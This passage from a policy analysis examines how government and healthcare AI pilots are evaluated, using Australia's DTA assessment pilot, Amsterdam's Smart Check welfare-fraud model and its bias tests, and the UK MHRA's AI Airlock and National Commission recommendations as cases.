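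The nine reported changes are the most encouraging result because they suggest the form affected decisions as well as paperwork. The DTA does not describe the changes, so they could range from a new privacy notice to a redesigned system. Thirteen of the 23 responses rated the process four out of five for usefulness, and none rated it five.

These numbers are small, so the 95 per cent Wilson interval for 15 out of 23 is wide, from about 45 to 81 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater, because the agencies were volunteers and five of the 21 did not return a survey. Some responses also covered several similar assessments. More importantly, the officials judged for themselves whether a risk was new to them, and nobody checked whether the risks were serious or whether the officials had missed worse ones. The DTA acknowledges that it studied the process of filling in the form rather than the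 content of the answers.

### Who decides that a use is low-risk

Officials found the risk rating hardest. When asked which sections were challenging, they mentioned it in 10 of 23 responses (43 per cent). Its questions were open-ended and covered social, ethical, legal and reputational harm. Participants said some officials "don't know what they don't know" about how AI can create or increase risks.

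The early exit depends entirely on this rating, so an official who overlooks a risk rates the use low and skips the sections most likely to reveal the mistake. The draft made this worse by asking officials to account for planned safeguards in their ratings. The official in the benefits office could assume that colleagues would spot any badly sorted letter and rate the risk as low, without ever having to show that they would spot it.

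The DTA lists misjudged ratings as one possible reason so few uses went on to the longer assessment. It could test this by having specialists rate the 22 uses again without seeing the original ratings. Even if they confirmed all 22, up to 13 per cent of low ratings in wider use could still be wrong, so the test would need more cases.

Officials also chose mostly simple, early-stage uses, often without sensitive data. Some participants reported that three months was too short and that other work took priority over a voluntary exercise. The form requires a new assessment when a project changes materially, but no project changed enough during the pilot to test this. The DTA also concluded that the pilot provided no strong evidence that high-risk uses need central oversight, but the pilot included only two such uses and so was unlikely to provide strong evidence either way.

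### What the DTA planned to change

The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced the findings in November 2025 and expected to release an updated tool later that year. It planned to clarify the risk questions and the legal review, add more objective criteria and guidance, and have officials rate risks before taking safeguards into account. It also planned to rename the tool from "assurance framework" to "impact assessment tool", to show that it adds to existing checks rather than replacing them.

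The DTA recommended a larger change in policy, which would make assessments of individual uses mandatory, with some flexibility in how agencies carry them out. Since September 2024, government policy had imposed duties on agencies as a whole but let each agency decide how to govern individual uses.

Rating risks before safeguards is a clear improvement, since it stops untested human review from making a project look safe. The pilot provides less support for making the whole form mandatory, because nobody had completed it for a risky use. Officials would probably finish a mandatory form more often, but the pressure to finish may also make them think less about their answers. The DTA could check this by testing the new version on a few dozen medium- and high-risk uses, with two independent assessors for each and enough time for the legal review.

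### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications investigators should examine. What the city expected from the system can be compared with what happened when people applied for benefits. Before the live test, the city completed several assessments, including one of human rights and algorithms known by its Dutch initials, IAMA. In a reply published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government describes the IAMA as a tool for mapping risks to human rights.

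Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers already screened each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit applicants at home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find real problems in a higher share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

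The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, to calculate a risk score, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age, but other information can be correlated with these. The city chose a type of model that allowed staff to inspect how it produced its scores.

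The training data differed from ordinary applications. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in everyday work, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. This difference affects how often a flag is correct. A hypothetical model might flag 45 per cent of the applications that deserve investigation and 25 per cent of the others. If half of all applications deserve investigation, 64 per cent of the flags are correct. If 7 per cent do, the model flags 26 per cent of all applicants, and only 12 per cent of those flags are correct.

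### How the city tested for bias

The city had to decide what it meant by fairness. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model, with these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
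| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

This choice can hide a difference between groups in how often the model wrongly flags people who do not merit investigation. If a share *b* of a group merits investigation and the model wrongly flags a share *r* of the rest, it wrongly flags *r*(1 − *b*) of the whole group. The figures in the table imply that *b* was about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of each group, it would have flagged 26 per cent of the Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation and 34 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants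 who did not. The values of *b* are also doubtful because they come from investigators' labels, which the city admitted were open to interpretation.

The city then carried out a shadow run on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications that the model flagged. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 per cent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

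The city made the same comparison for its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse among cases that had not merited it. In tests, this removed most of the difference by nationality. The difference between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the correction might not protect people who belong to several groups at once, such as women with a migration background.

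### The clients' council

In autumn 2021, the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included people on benefits and advocates for them. After the council objected, the city dropped some of the information it had considered using, including age. The members remained opposed, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. They also called it disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

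The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, and the city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the council would probably never have accepted Smart Check because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. According to the Pulitzer Center, members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the live test.

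Openresearch Amsterdam's *Citizen panel*, a city page about public participation, says the Participation Council gave "valuable input" on an algorithm that the city "eventually discontinued". The page does not mention that the council had asked the city to stop. The city has since repealed the ordinance that established the council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), so it could not consult the same body about a similar system today.

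The proportionality objection is strong, but it also applies to caseworkers, whose suspicions led to needless investigations too. The council's members had long considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory, and the city's test gave that view some support. Investigators also look for honest mistakes, so the 3 per cent figure understates how many applications need correction.

### The live test

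The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, is titled *Researchworthiness* and describes how staff were supposed to use Smart Check. When the model flagged an application, an enforcement officer first checked whether it deserved investigation. If it did, a second officer investigated and gave advice, and a third employee, from the income department, made the decision. Staff in that department could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city trained employees to use the model's output and wrote instructions against relying on it too much.

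Accounts of the screening differ. The Pulitzer Center's article states that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. The officer's check of flagged applications may explain part of the difference. The dates also differ. The register gives April to July 2023, and Lighthouse Reports' analysis gives June to August.

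The model screened nearly 1,600 live applications. It was supposed to reduce investigations but led to more, and the share of investigations that found problems barely changed. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold for flagging was too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it.

The bias was harder to explain. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. This reversed the first version's bias and resembled the caseworkers' bias.

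The difference between men and women may be partly due to chance. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 12.2 per cent of the women. That difference of 2.2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, so it would not be statistically significant. If the model had wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, the difference would be just large enough to be significant. In the 10 per cent case, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias. At the pilot's pace, collecting them would have taken a year or more.

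De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to refine and test the model. He acknowledged the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with such bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an overview of the investigation, instead dates the end of the project to autumn 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

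Outsiders could examine these results because the city released the model and its documentation. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned the totals. The newsroom had to take these totals partly on trust, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures, but the newsroom found no sign of manipulation.

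### Did the oversight work?

The withdrawal is good evidence that some parts of the oversight worked. The city had decided to monitor bias and accuracy, found that the model failed on both, and had an official with the authority to end the project. He ended it after years of work, against the wishes of the team that built it. Many organisations would have been tempted to adjust the threshold and continue.

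However, the live period had ended by September, according to the register. The November decision therefore prevented further use but did not end the test early for the applicants in it. The published accounts of the pilot do not include a preset level of bias at which it would be stopped.

There is little evidence about the employees who checked individual cases. As in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, bias is visible only across many cases, so an officer reading one application at a time can't see it. The officer could still protect individual applicants by rejecting wrong flags before an investigation began. Neither Lighthouse Reports nor the Pulitzer Center says how many wrong flags officers removed at that first check, which the city would need to know to judge this safeguard. Wrongly flagged applicants may have faced anything from a short delay to a home visit.

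The assessments made beforehand were less reliable. In the register, the city had predicted that the model would treat groups more equally than its current process, choose cases better than staff, and lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. The live results did not support any of these predictions. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still presents all three as advantages.

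Critics could argue that the city should have rejected the system before anyone's application depended on it. By early 2023, the city knew that the first version was biased, that its labels were subjective, and that the people it would affect wanted the project stopped. De Zwart considered it wrong in principle to judge people by data about others' past behaviour. On that view, the pilot was unnecessary because no result could have made the system acceptable.

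The case for rejecting the model outright is weaker for those who would accept one that was fair and accurate. The tests before the live period looked promising, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that one can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. If she is right, some test on real applications was unavoidable.

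The decision to go live with the corrected model at that point is the hardest part of the pilot to defend, because the city could have tested it without affecting anyone. It could have repeated its shadow run on new applications while caseworkers continued to make the real selections. Investigators could have examined the model's flags without consequences for applicants, as they had done for the first version, along with a sample of applications that neither the model nor the caseworkers had flagged. This would have taken longer and revealed less about the staff, but it could have exposed the excess of flags, and probably the change in bias, before any applicant faced a needless investigation.

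Stopping the pilot also returned applicants to a process the city's own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to this process was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but postponed it several times. It could at least test its caseworkers each year with the test it had designed for the model, and give the same official the authority to change how caseworkers select people for investigation.

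## How much weight pilot findings can bear, and how they reach regulation

Amsterdam's pilot informed a decision about one system in one city, but regulators often want to use a pilot to justify requirements for every hospital, bank or public body they oversee.

Suppose a hospital has tested a checklist that helps doctors look for wrong allergies, wrong doses and invented symptoms in notes written by an AI scribe. It randomly assigned eight doctors to use the checklist and eight to work as usual. Those with the checklist caught 80 per cent of the errors planted in the notes, and the others caught 60 per cent. Should a regulator require the checklist in every hospital that uses an AI scribe?

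### From one result to a general rule

The case for requiring hospitals to use a checklist that was piloted at one hospital has five premises: the result is real, the pilot hospital is typical, the effect lasts when everyone uses the checklist, inspectors can check compliance, and the benefit exceeds the cost. A pilot usually provides direct evidence only for the first.

If each group read 100 seeded errors, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points. The margin grows to about 18 if the doctors differ from one another as much as in the earlier examples (*ρ* = 0.1). The checklist probably helped, but the true gain could be as small as 2 points.

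The hospital may also be unusual. Suppose it gives doctors protected time for reading, only a quarter of hospitals do the same, and the checklist doesn't help without that time. The average gain across all hospitals would then be 5 points. The AI Airlock raises similar doubts, because even a random draw from applicants to its second phase would have been a poor sample of the AI that hospitals use. The MHRA reports that 76 per cent of those applications came from micro and small enterprises, and 68 per cent involved operational prototypes or products at a pre-clinical stage. Only 14 per cent involved products already on the market, which are the ones hospitals can buy.

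Doctors may use a new checklist carefully while researchers are watching and then lose interest. If half the effect fades within a year, the average gain drops to 2.5 points. Inspectors can easily confirm that doctors ticked the boxes, but not that they looked for the errors. If only 60 per cent of doctors really use the checklist, the gain falls further, to 1.5 points.

By this stage, each extra correction takes much more time. A hospital with 100,000 notes a year and errors in 2 per cent of drafts would correct 400 more errors if it matched the pilot's result. At 20 seconds per note, the checklist would take about 556 hours, or 1.4 hours per extra correction. With a gain of 1.5 percentage points, the average hospital would correct only 30 more errors. The doctors who actually used the checklist would spend about 333 hours on it, or 11 hours per extra correction. That may be worthwhile for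 wrong drug doses, but probably not for minor slips.

A narrower rule could do better. In hospitals with protected reading time, the gain would still be 6 points after the same fading and uneven use, and each extra correction would take about 2.8 hours. The regulator might require the reading time first and recommend the checklist only where doctors have that time.

Doubts about the premises also add up. If a regulator is 80 per cent sure of each of five independent premises, it can be only 33 per cent sure that all five hold. To be 80 per cent sure of the conclusion, it would need to be about 96 per cent sure of each premise. Regulators can't always wait for that, since patients may come to harm while they wait. A recommendation that hospitals can ignore and the regulator can withdraw needs less certainty than a legal duty.

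### Matching the evidence to the rule

| What the regulator does | Evidence that may be enough | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies a gap in guidance | One well-documented failure | DeepX Health found no UK route for a proportionate review of a staged reduction in human checks |
| Publishes an example of good practice | A few cases that worked, with a description of the conditions | The FCA's short case studies |
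| Asks organisations to measure something | Evidence that it can change and that they can measure it at a reasonable cost | The MHRA's advice to monitor whether human review remains meaningful |
| Requires a specific procedure | Several comparisons in typical organisations, including costs | None from these programmes |
| Sets a binding number | Repeated, independent measurements with shared definitions | None from these programmes |

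One failure can reveal a gap in guidance, because a single uncovered case is enough to show that the guidance is incomplete. But one failure doesn't show how common the problem is. The company may also have misread the rules, or missed a document that answers its question. In the AI Airlock's pilot phase, the MHRA chose five to ten documents for close review on each regulatory challenge, and it acknowledges that it may have missed relevant information. It also used the word "gap" for anything that could be improved, from unclear wording to a loophole in legislation. A list of such gaps is a good starting point for specialists, but they should check each one before anyone rewrites a rule.

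A binding numerical standard needs far more evidence than one pilot can provide. Suppose a regulator wants reviewers at every hospital to catch at least 80 per cent of errors because one pilot achieved that. If true catch rates vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a single hospital could be 20 points from the average. Precise measurements at 16 randomly chosen hospitals would narrow the uncertainty about the average to about 5 points either way. But even if the average turned out to be 80 per cent, about half of all hospitals would fall below the standard.

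Testing whether hospitals meet a minimum catch rate would also produce some wrong results. If the minimum were 80 per cent, a hospital with a true catch rate of 85 per cent would have a 12 per cent chance of failing a test with 50 seeded errors. A hospital that planted its own errors could pass by choosing easy ones. A fair minimum would therefore need a common set of errors and an outside tester.

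### Who produced the evidence

If a company reports that guidance doesn't answer its question, anyone can check by reading the guidance, but outsiders need access to the test to check a company's report on how well its own safeguards work.

In the AI Airlock's pilot phase, the MHRA did not see the test datasets or review the candidates' technical files, and in phase 2 the candidates ran the tests and analysed the results. But according to the MHRA, its staff wrote the test plans with the candidates, helped them interpret early findings and refined how they framed the results before the analysis. This is a sensible way to explore a new problem. A committee of outside experts also questioned the work, but its role was to advise rather than to repeat the measurements.

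The phase 2 workshops, which the MHRA describes as a way of validating key findings, took place in February 2026, before the candidates who ran technical tests finished their testing and analysis in April and May. The delegates could therefore challenge the early conclusions but not the final figures.

The MHRA also discloses other weaknesses. In the pilot phase, it worked with Philips Healthcare on 4,000 synthetic radiology reports written by a language model. MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records, was both training data for a model in the project and the basis for the tests, although good practice is to keep training and test data separate. Nobody had time to assess the clinical accuracy of the product's summaries. In AutoMedica's project on clinical guidelines, trainees were overrepresented among the participating clinicians. Publishing these weaknesses is useful because readers can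 then give the results less weight.

A company's interests may also influence which gaps it looks for. A developer has more reason to report that an approval takes too long than that its product reached the market too easily. The AI Airlock partly corrected for this by inviting clinicians, patient representatives and other regulators to its workshops. Some of the committee's experts pointed out, for example, that nobody verifies the stated purpose of a Class I device when it enters the market.

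Regulators could make the evidence more independent without running every test themselves. They could keep a set of test cases hidden until the developer has finished its product, and ask for the analysis plan before the results exist. Outside clinicians could regrade 100 notes chosen at random from those the company's software had passed. If they found no serious errors, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of serious errors among passed notes at about 3 per cent. Privacy law need not prevent such checks, as Amsterdam showed when it ran journalists' tests on its own records.

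### The outside evaluations of the AI Airlock

The MHRA commissioned an outside evaluation of each phase. Carl Macrae led the University of Nottingham's evaluation of the pilot phase. His team attended meetings and workshops, analysed documents and feedback surveys, and held 29 interview sessions with 25 people, according to the MHRA. They interviewed two members of each candidate organisation near the end of test planning and again near the end of the pilot. They also held three focus groups with MHRA staff and gave the staff feedback throughout. This feedback helped the staff improve the programme but made the evaluators a little less detached from it.

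Participants found the selection fair and the work open and collaborative, and many saw the workshops as central. Candidates said they had learned about regulation and improved their safety testing. They also said that test plans took longer to write than expected and that the short timetable limited how deeply they could investigate. One interviewee thought some workshops had too many people, not all of whom contributed. Participants widely agreed that the main product should be practical, public guidance.

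Woodnewton, a research agency, evaluated the second phase through interviews, observation and questionnaires, drawing on the views of firms, patients, other stakeholders and the programme team. According to the MHRA's summary, satisfaction was again high, and people valued having regulators and manufacturers in the same room. Some found the workshops too theoretical, unevenly run or dominated by regulatory specialists. The programme's technical experts thought tests should last 6 to 12 months. The most consistent concern was again that the findings should lead to clearer guidance for the whole system.

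These evaluations are good evidence that participants found the programme worthwhile. They assessed how well the MHRA ran it and what people learned, but not whether patients were safer. Measuring that would have been nearly impossible, because the AI's outputs were not used in patients' care and the guidance that might change practice was still to come.

To find out whether the programme improves safety, the MHRA could introduce its guidance at 20 hospitals in random order and measure their catch rates, missed errors and reading times before and after. This would test the guidance itself, and it would probably cost more than either evaluation.

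### From the AI Airlock to the National Commission

The MHRA's proposals on human oversight show how a finding moves from a pilot towards regulation. In October 2025, after the FAMOS project, the MHRA called for guidance on alarm thresholds and on who should monitor the way people use AI. Its report on the second phase, published in June 2026, contains 31 detailed recommendations. The first is for guidance on when having a person in the loop counts as meaningful oversight, how to demonstrate this, and how to evaluate whether the oversight becomes less effective.

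Under other recommendations, manufacturers should validate human review for their own product, and approved bodies, which assess higher-risk devices, should consider whether the review remains adequate over the product's life. The guidance on human oversight is not among the four main recommendations in the report's summary, which concern change control plans, the definition of a medical device, laboratory diagnostics and products outside device law.

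The MHRA proposes asking manufacturers that rely on human review to show that the review works. Workshop opinions and the ambiguous rise in agreement at Glasgow are strong enough evidence for that request, though they couldn't justify a minimum catch rate.

The next step was the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent advisory body that the MHRA set up in September 2025. It published its final report on 10 September 2026. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* counts 44 recommendations, of which 23 concern regulation across a product's life, 11 shared responsibility, and 10 trust and transparency.

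Two of the Commission's proposals are directly relevant to pilots. The first is staged authorisation. Hospitals would use a new AI model under close supervision and tight limits, and the model would receive fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and performed well. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the press release for the report, compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. The second is continuous monitoring in real use, which would replace reliance on a single approval.

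Staged authorisation would make the pilot a normal part of approval, but it could also build in selection bias. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the early stage could involve healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. This is sensible for patient safety, but the evidence for full authorisation would then come from the best-prepared hospitals. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors there and 40 per cent elsewhere, errors will be three times as likely to get past review in the other hospitals. The MHRA could add a stage in ordinary hospitals, or make full authorisation conditional on hospitals providing the same training and reading time as the first ones did.

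Continuous monitoring would help only if it covered reviewers as well as the AI. In *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the University of Cambridge's ai@cam warns that a "human in the loop" can become a superficial form of governance, in which a person is nominally responsible for a decision that the system has already shaped. The Commission recommends that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors, meaning how people use and misuse equipment. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety problems in England, welcomes this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). It has also opened an investigation into AI scribes in hospitals, which could provide evidence from outside the companies that make them.

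The monitoring would also need funding. Mondaq expects a greater burden on organisations that use AI, which would have to collect performance data and respond to them. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which researched public opinion for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to do this.

Responsibility for missed errors is another difficulty. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors, welcomes the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", blamed for failures they couldn't realistically have prevented. A rule requiring clinicians to sign every note without time to read it would put them in that position. The Commission recommends that contracts between manufacturers and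 healthcare providers specify who is responsible for each risk control.

### What the Commission credits to the AI Airlock

The MHRA says that the AI Airlock's findings informed the work of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The Commission's own account gives this some support. When it published its evidence in June 2026, it listed insights from the AI Airlock among its sources, along with polls, surveys, public workshops and a call for evidence.

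The announcements of the final recommendations don't credit any single recommendation to the AI Airlock. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare says the recommendations are based on the call for evidence, public events, roundtables and working groups. In the press release, continuous monitoring is presented as a response to the Health Foundation's research, in which 78 members of the public discussed AI at workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. The participants considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI in healthcare. The research is good evidence of what the public wants, but it doesn't show whether oversight catches errors.

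Some of the Commission's proposals closely resemble the AI Airlock's, but the resemblance can't show who influenced whom. For example, both propose a legal basis for change control plans. The US medical device regulator already uses such plans, so the Commission could easily have reached the same conclusion without the sandbox. Others can claim influence on similar grounds. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, by the technology trade association techUK, reports that six of the ten key findings in the Commission's evidence matched techUK's positions.

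The Commission now also influences the AI Airlock, as the test themes for the pilot's third phase draw on its recommendations, according to Gowling WLG. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says the phase will focus on post-market surveillance and the safe management of AI devices throughout their life. A result in favour of continuous monitoring will count as independent confirmation only if the tests could also have shown that monitoring was too expensive or missed the important errors.

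### What is in force

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 and set out initial next steps for each, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the response introduces no immediate legal changes. The response commits the MHRA to ten priorities for the next year, including stronger checks on products after release, better risk controls in real use, and training for staff.

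Some of the larger reforms need new legislation. The Health Bill would let ministers create a licensing system for medical devices, and the MHRA could then assess devices itself instead of relying on approved bodies. The bill leaves the details to later regulations, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). Change control plans had no formal place in UK device law when the MHRA reported on the AI Airlock's second phase.

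Regulations made in 2024 already require manufacturers to monitor their devices after release. These regulations predate the AI Airlock's findings, so they are not an example of a pilot changing the law. They emphasise continuous monitoring of a device's performance, but the MHRA acknowledges that it is unclear which aspects of an AI system manufacturers should monitor, how often, and which signals matter. Hospitals still have no binding standard for proving that their doctors catch errors.

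Guidance on AI medical devices may not cover a hospital's AI scribe. HTN reports that recent MHRA guidance on voice technology confirms that some products fall outside current device law if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The MHRA advises users of these products to consider carefully what they need for safe use. This gives the hospital more responsibility, although the exemption applies to products whose output a clinician is supposed to check. The MHRA anticipated the problem in its report on the second phase, which recommends that developers, hospitals and professional bodies agree on how to manage products outside the MHRA's remit.

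### Practice examples and exit reports

The FCA chose a quicker route with its examples of good and poor practice, which add no new rules. An example needs less evidence than a requirement, and the FCA can easily replace it when the technology changes. But because the FCA also supervises the firms, they may treat the examples as unofficial requirements. The FCA could make each example more useful by also publishing how the firm knew the practice worked.

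Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, in its 2024 wording, requires the authority that runs a sandbox to write an exit report on each project's activities, results and lessons. The provider can use the report as evidence that its system complies with the Act. Other authorities and assessment bodies must take it positively into account, with the aim of speeding up their own assessments to a reasonable extent. Taking part in an EU sandbox therefore has a formal value that selection for the AI Airlock lacks.

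This makes the quality of the tests more important, but outsiders may be unable to judge it because the authority can publish an exit report only if the provider agrees. Each authority must also send the EU's AI Office and the board of national authorities an annual report on good practice, incidents and lessons, and publish it or a summary online. These annual reports could show patterns across projects, but they will show little about whether reviewers catch errors unless the authorities ask for the same measurements from every project.

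### Criticisms of sandboxes

Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Sandboxes make this more likely because officials work closely with a few companies for months and depend on them for data. Companies may also recommend rules that suit them. TORTUS AI, which already has a system for reducing hallucinations, concluded that developers of all AI scribes should consider one. In the Commission's press release, Haris Shuaib of Newton's Tree, which sells AI monitoring, praised the proposal for continuous monitoring. Both recommendations may be right, but regulators should look for support from people who wouldn't profit from them.

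Defenders reply that a regulator that keeps away from companies will write rules for products it doesn't understand. One stakeholder told the Nottingham evaluators that the AI Airlock's team and committee formed a "firewall" that preserved independence from the companies. The Commission also recommended measures that manufacturers probably didn't want, such as fines and closer scrutiny of products that developers now certify themselves. This is reassuring, but the strongest safeguard would be to give a product's critics as much access to the evidence as its maker has.

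A second complaint is that sandboxes give participants an unfair advantage. Few applicants to the AI Airlock get in, and those who do have months of contact with the regulator. Supporters argue that small companies benefit most, because large ones can already afford regulatory lawyers. Publishing the lessons also lets competitors benefit from written guidance, but not from the personal contacts and informal advice that participants keep.

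Publicity can make selection look like approval. The MHRA makes clear that selection is not approval, but candidates told the Nottingham evaluators that taking part had raised their profile and strengthened their legitimacy. A hospital manager who reads that a scribe "took part in the regulator's sandbox" may not know that the regulator never verified its test results. The MHRA could require participants to disclose this whenever they mention the programme in advertising.

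Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues studied the FCA's earlier sandbox for fintech (financial technology) companies in *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements. Firms that entered the sandbox raised 15 per cent more capital afterwards than firms that didn't, and their chance of raising capital rose by 50 per cent. The results suggest that investors had better information about these firms and that the sandbox reduced regulatory costs or uncertainty.

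The study measured funding rather than safety. Investors may have learned that the products were sound, or only that the regulator was unlikely to block them. Neither would show that customers lost less money or that staff caught more mistakes. To study oversight in a comparable way, researchers would compare firms that narrowly won or missed a place in a sandbox on their later incidents and the share of mistakes their staff caught. The AI Airlock, with seven participants in a phase, is far too small for this, so researchers would have to combine several programmes.

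Unpublished failures are the most serious problem in learning from pilots. Suppose 20 hospitals each test a checklist that does nothing. There is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will find a statistically significant benefit by luck (1 − 0.975<sup>20</sup>). If hospitals publish only when they find a benefit, readers will see the lucky result and none of the failures. Companies object that publishing every failure would expose trade secrets and discourage candour, which justifies withholding some details but not hiding that a test took place and found no benefit. The AI Airlock set a good example by publishing TORTUS AI's finding that one of its two safeguards had no significant effect on real data.

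### What a useful pilot report would disclose

A report on the hospital's checklist should first explain how participants came to take part. If the hospital invited 12 clinics and three declined because they were short of staff, readers need to know, since those three may be the most like other hospitals. The report should also describe the doctors' experience and training, how many patients they saw and how long they had for each note. It should name the version of the scribe and state whether it changed during the pilot.

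The results should include counts as well as percentages. "Doctors with the checklist caught 80 of 100 seeded errors, including 45 of 50 invented symptoms and 35 of 50 omissions" gives another hospital much more information than "the checklist improved safety". The report should give the same figures for doctors without the checklist, how many correct notes each group spoiled, and the error rate before review. Readers also need the margin of error, the number of errors each doctor saw, and an account of any missing data.

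The hospital should publish its original plan and explain every departure from it. Readers could then see whether it chose its measure of success before the results came in. If it set a stopping limit, it should report how close the pilot came to that limit, what happened to any patients affected by errors, and who had the authority to stop the pilot.

The report should also state who paid for the pilot, chose the test cases, graded the notes and analysed the data, and whether anyone outside the hospital and the developer could check the work. It should list the costs, including the hours staff spent on training and support, because a procedure that needs a researcher in every clinic may be unaffordable elsewhere even if it works well.

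Very little of this requires confidential information. Where it does, the hospital could give the full data to the regulator and publish the totals. The regulator could publicly list every pilot when it starts, with its main question and measure, so that anyone could later see which ones never reported a result.
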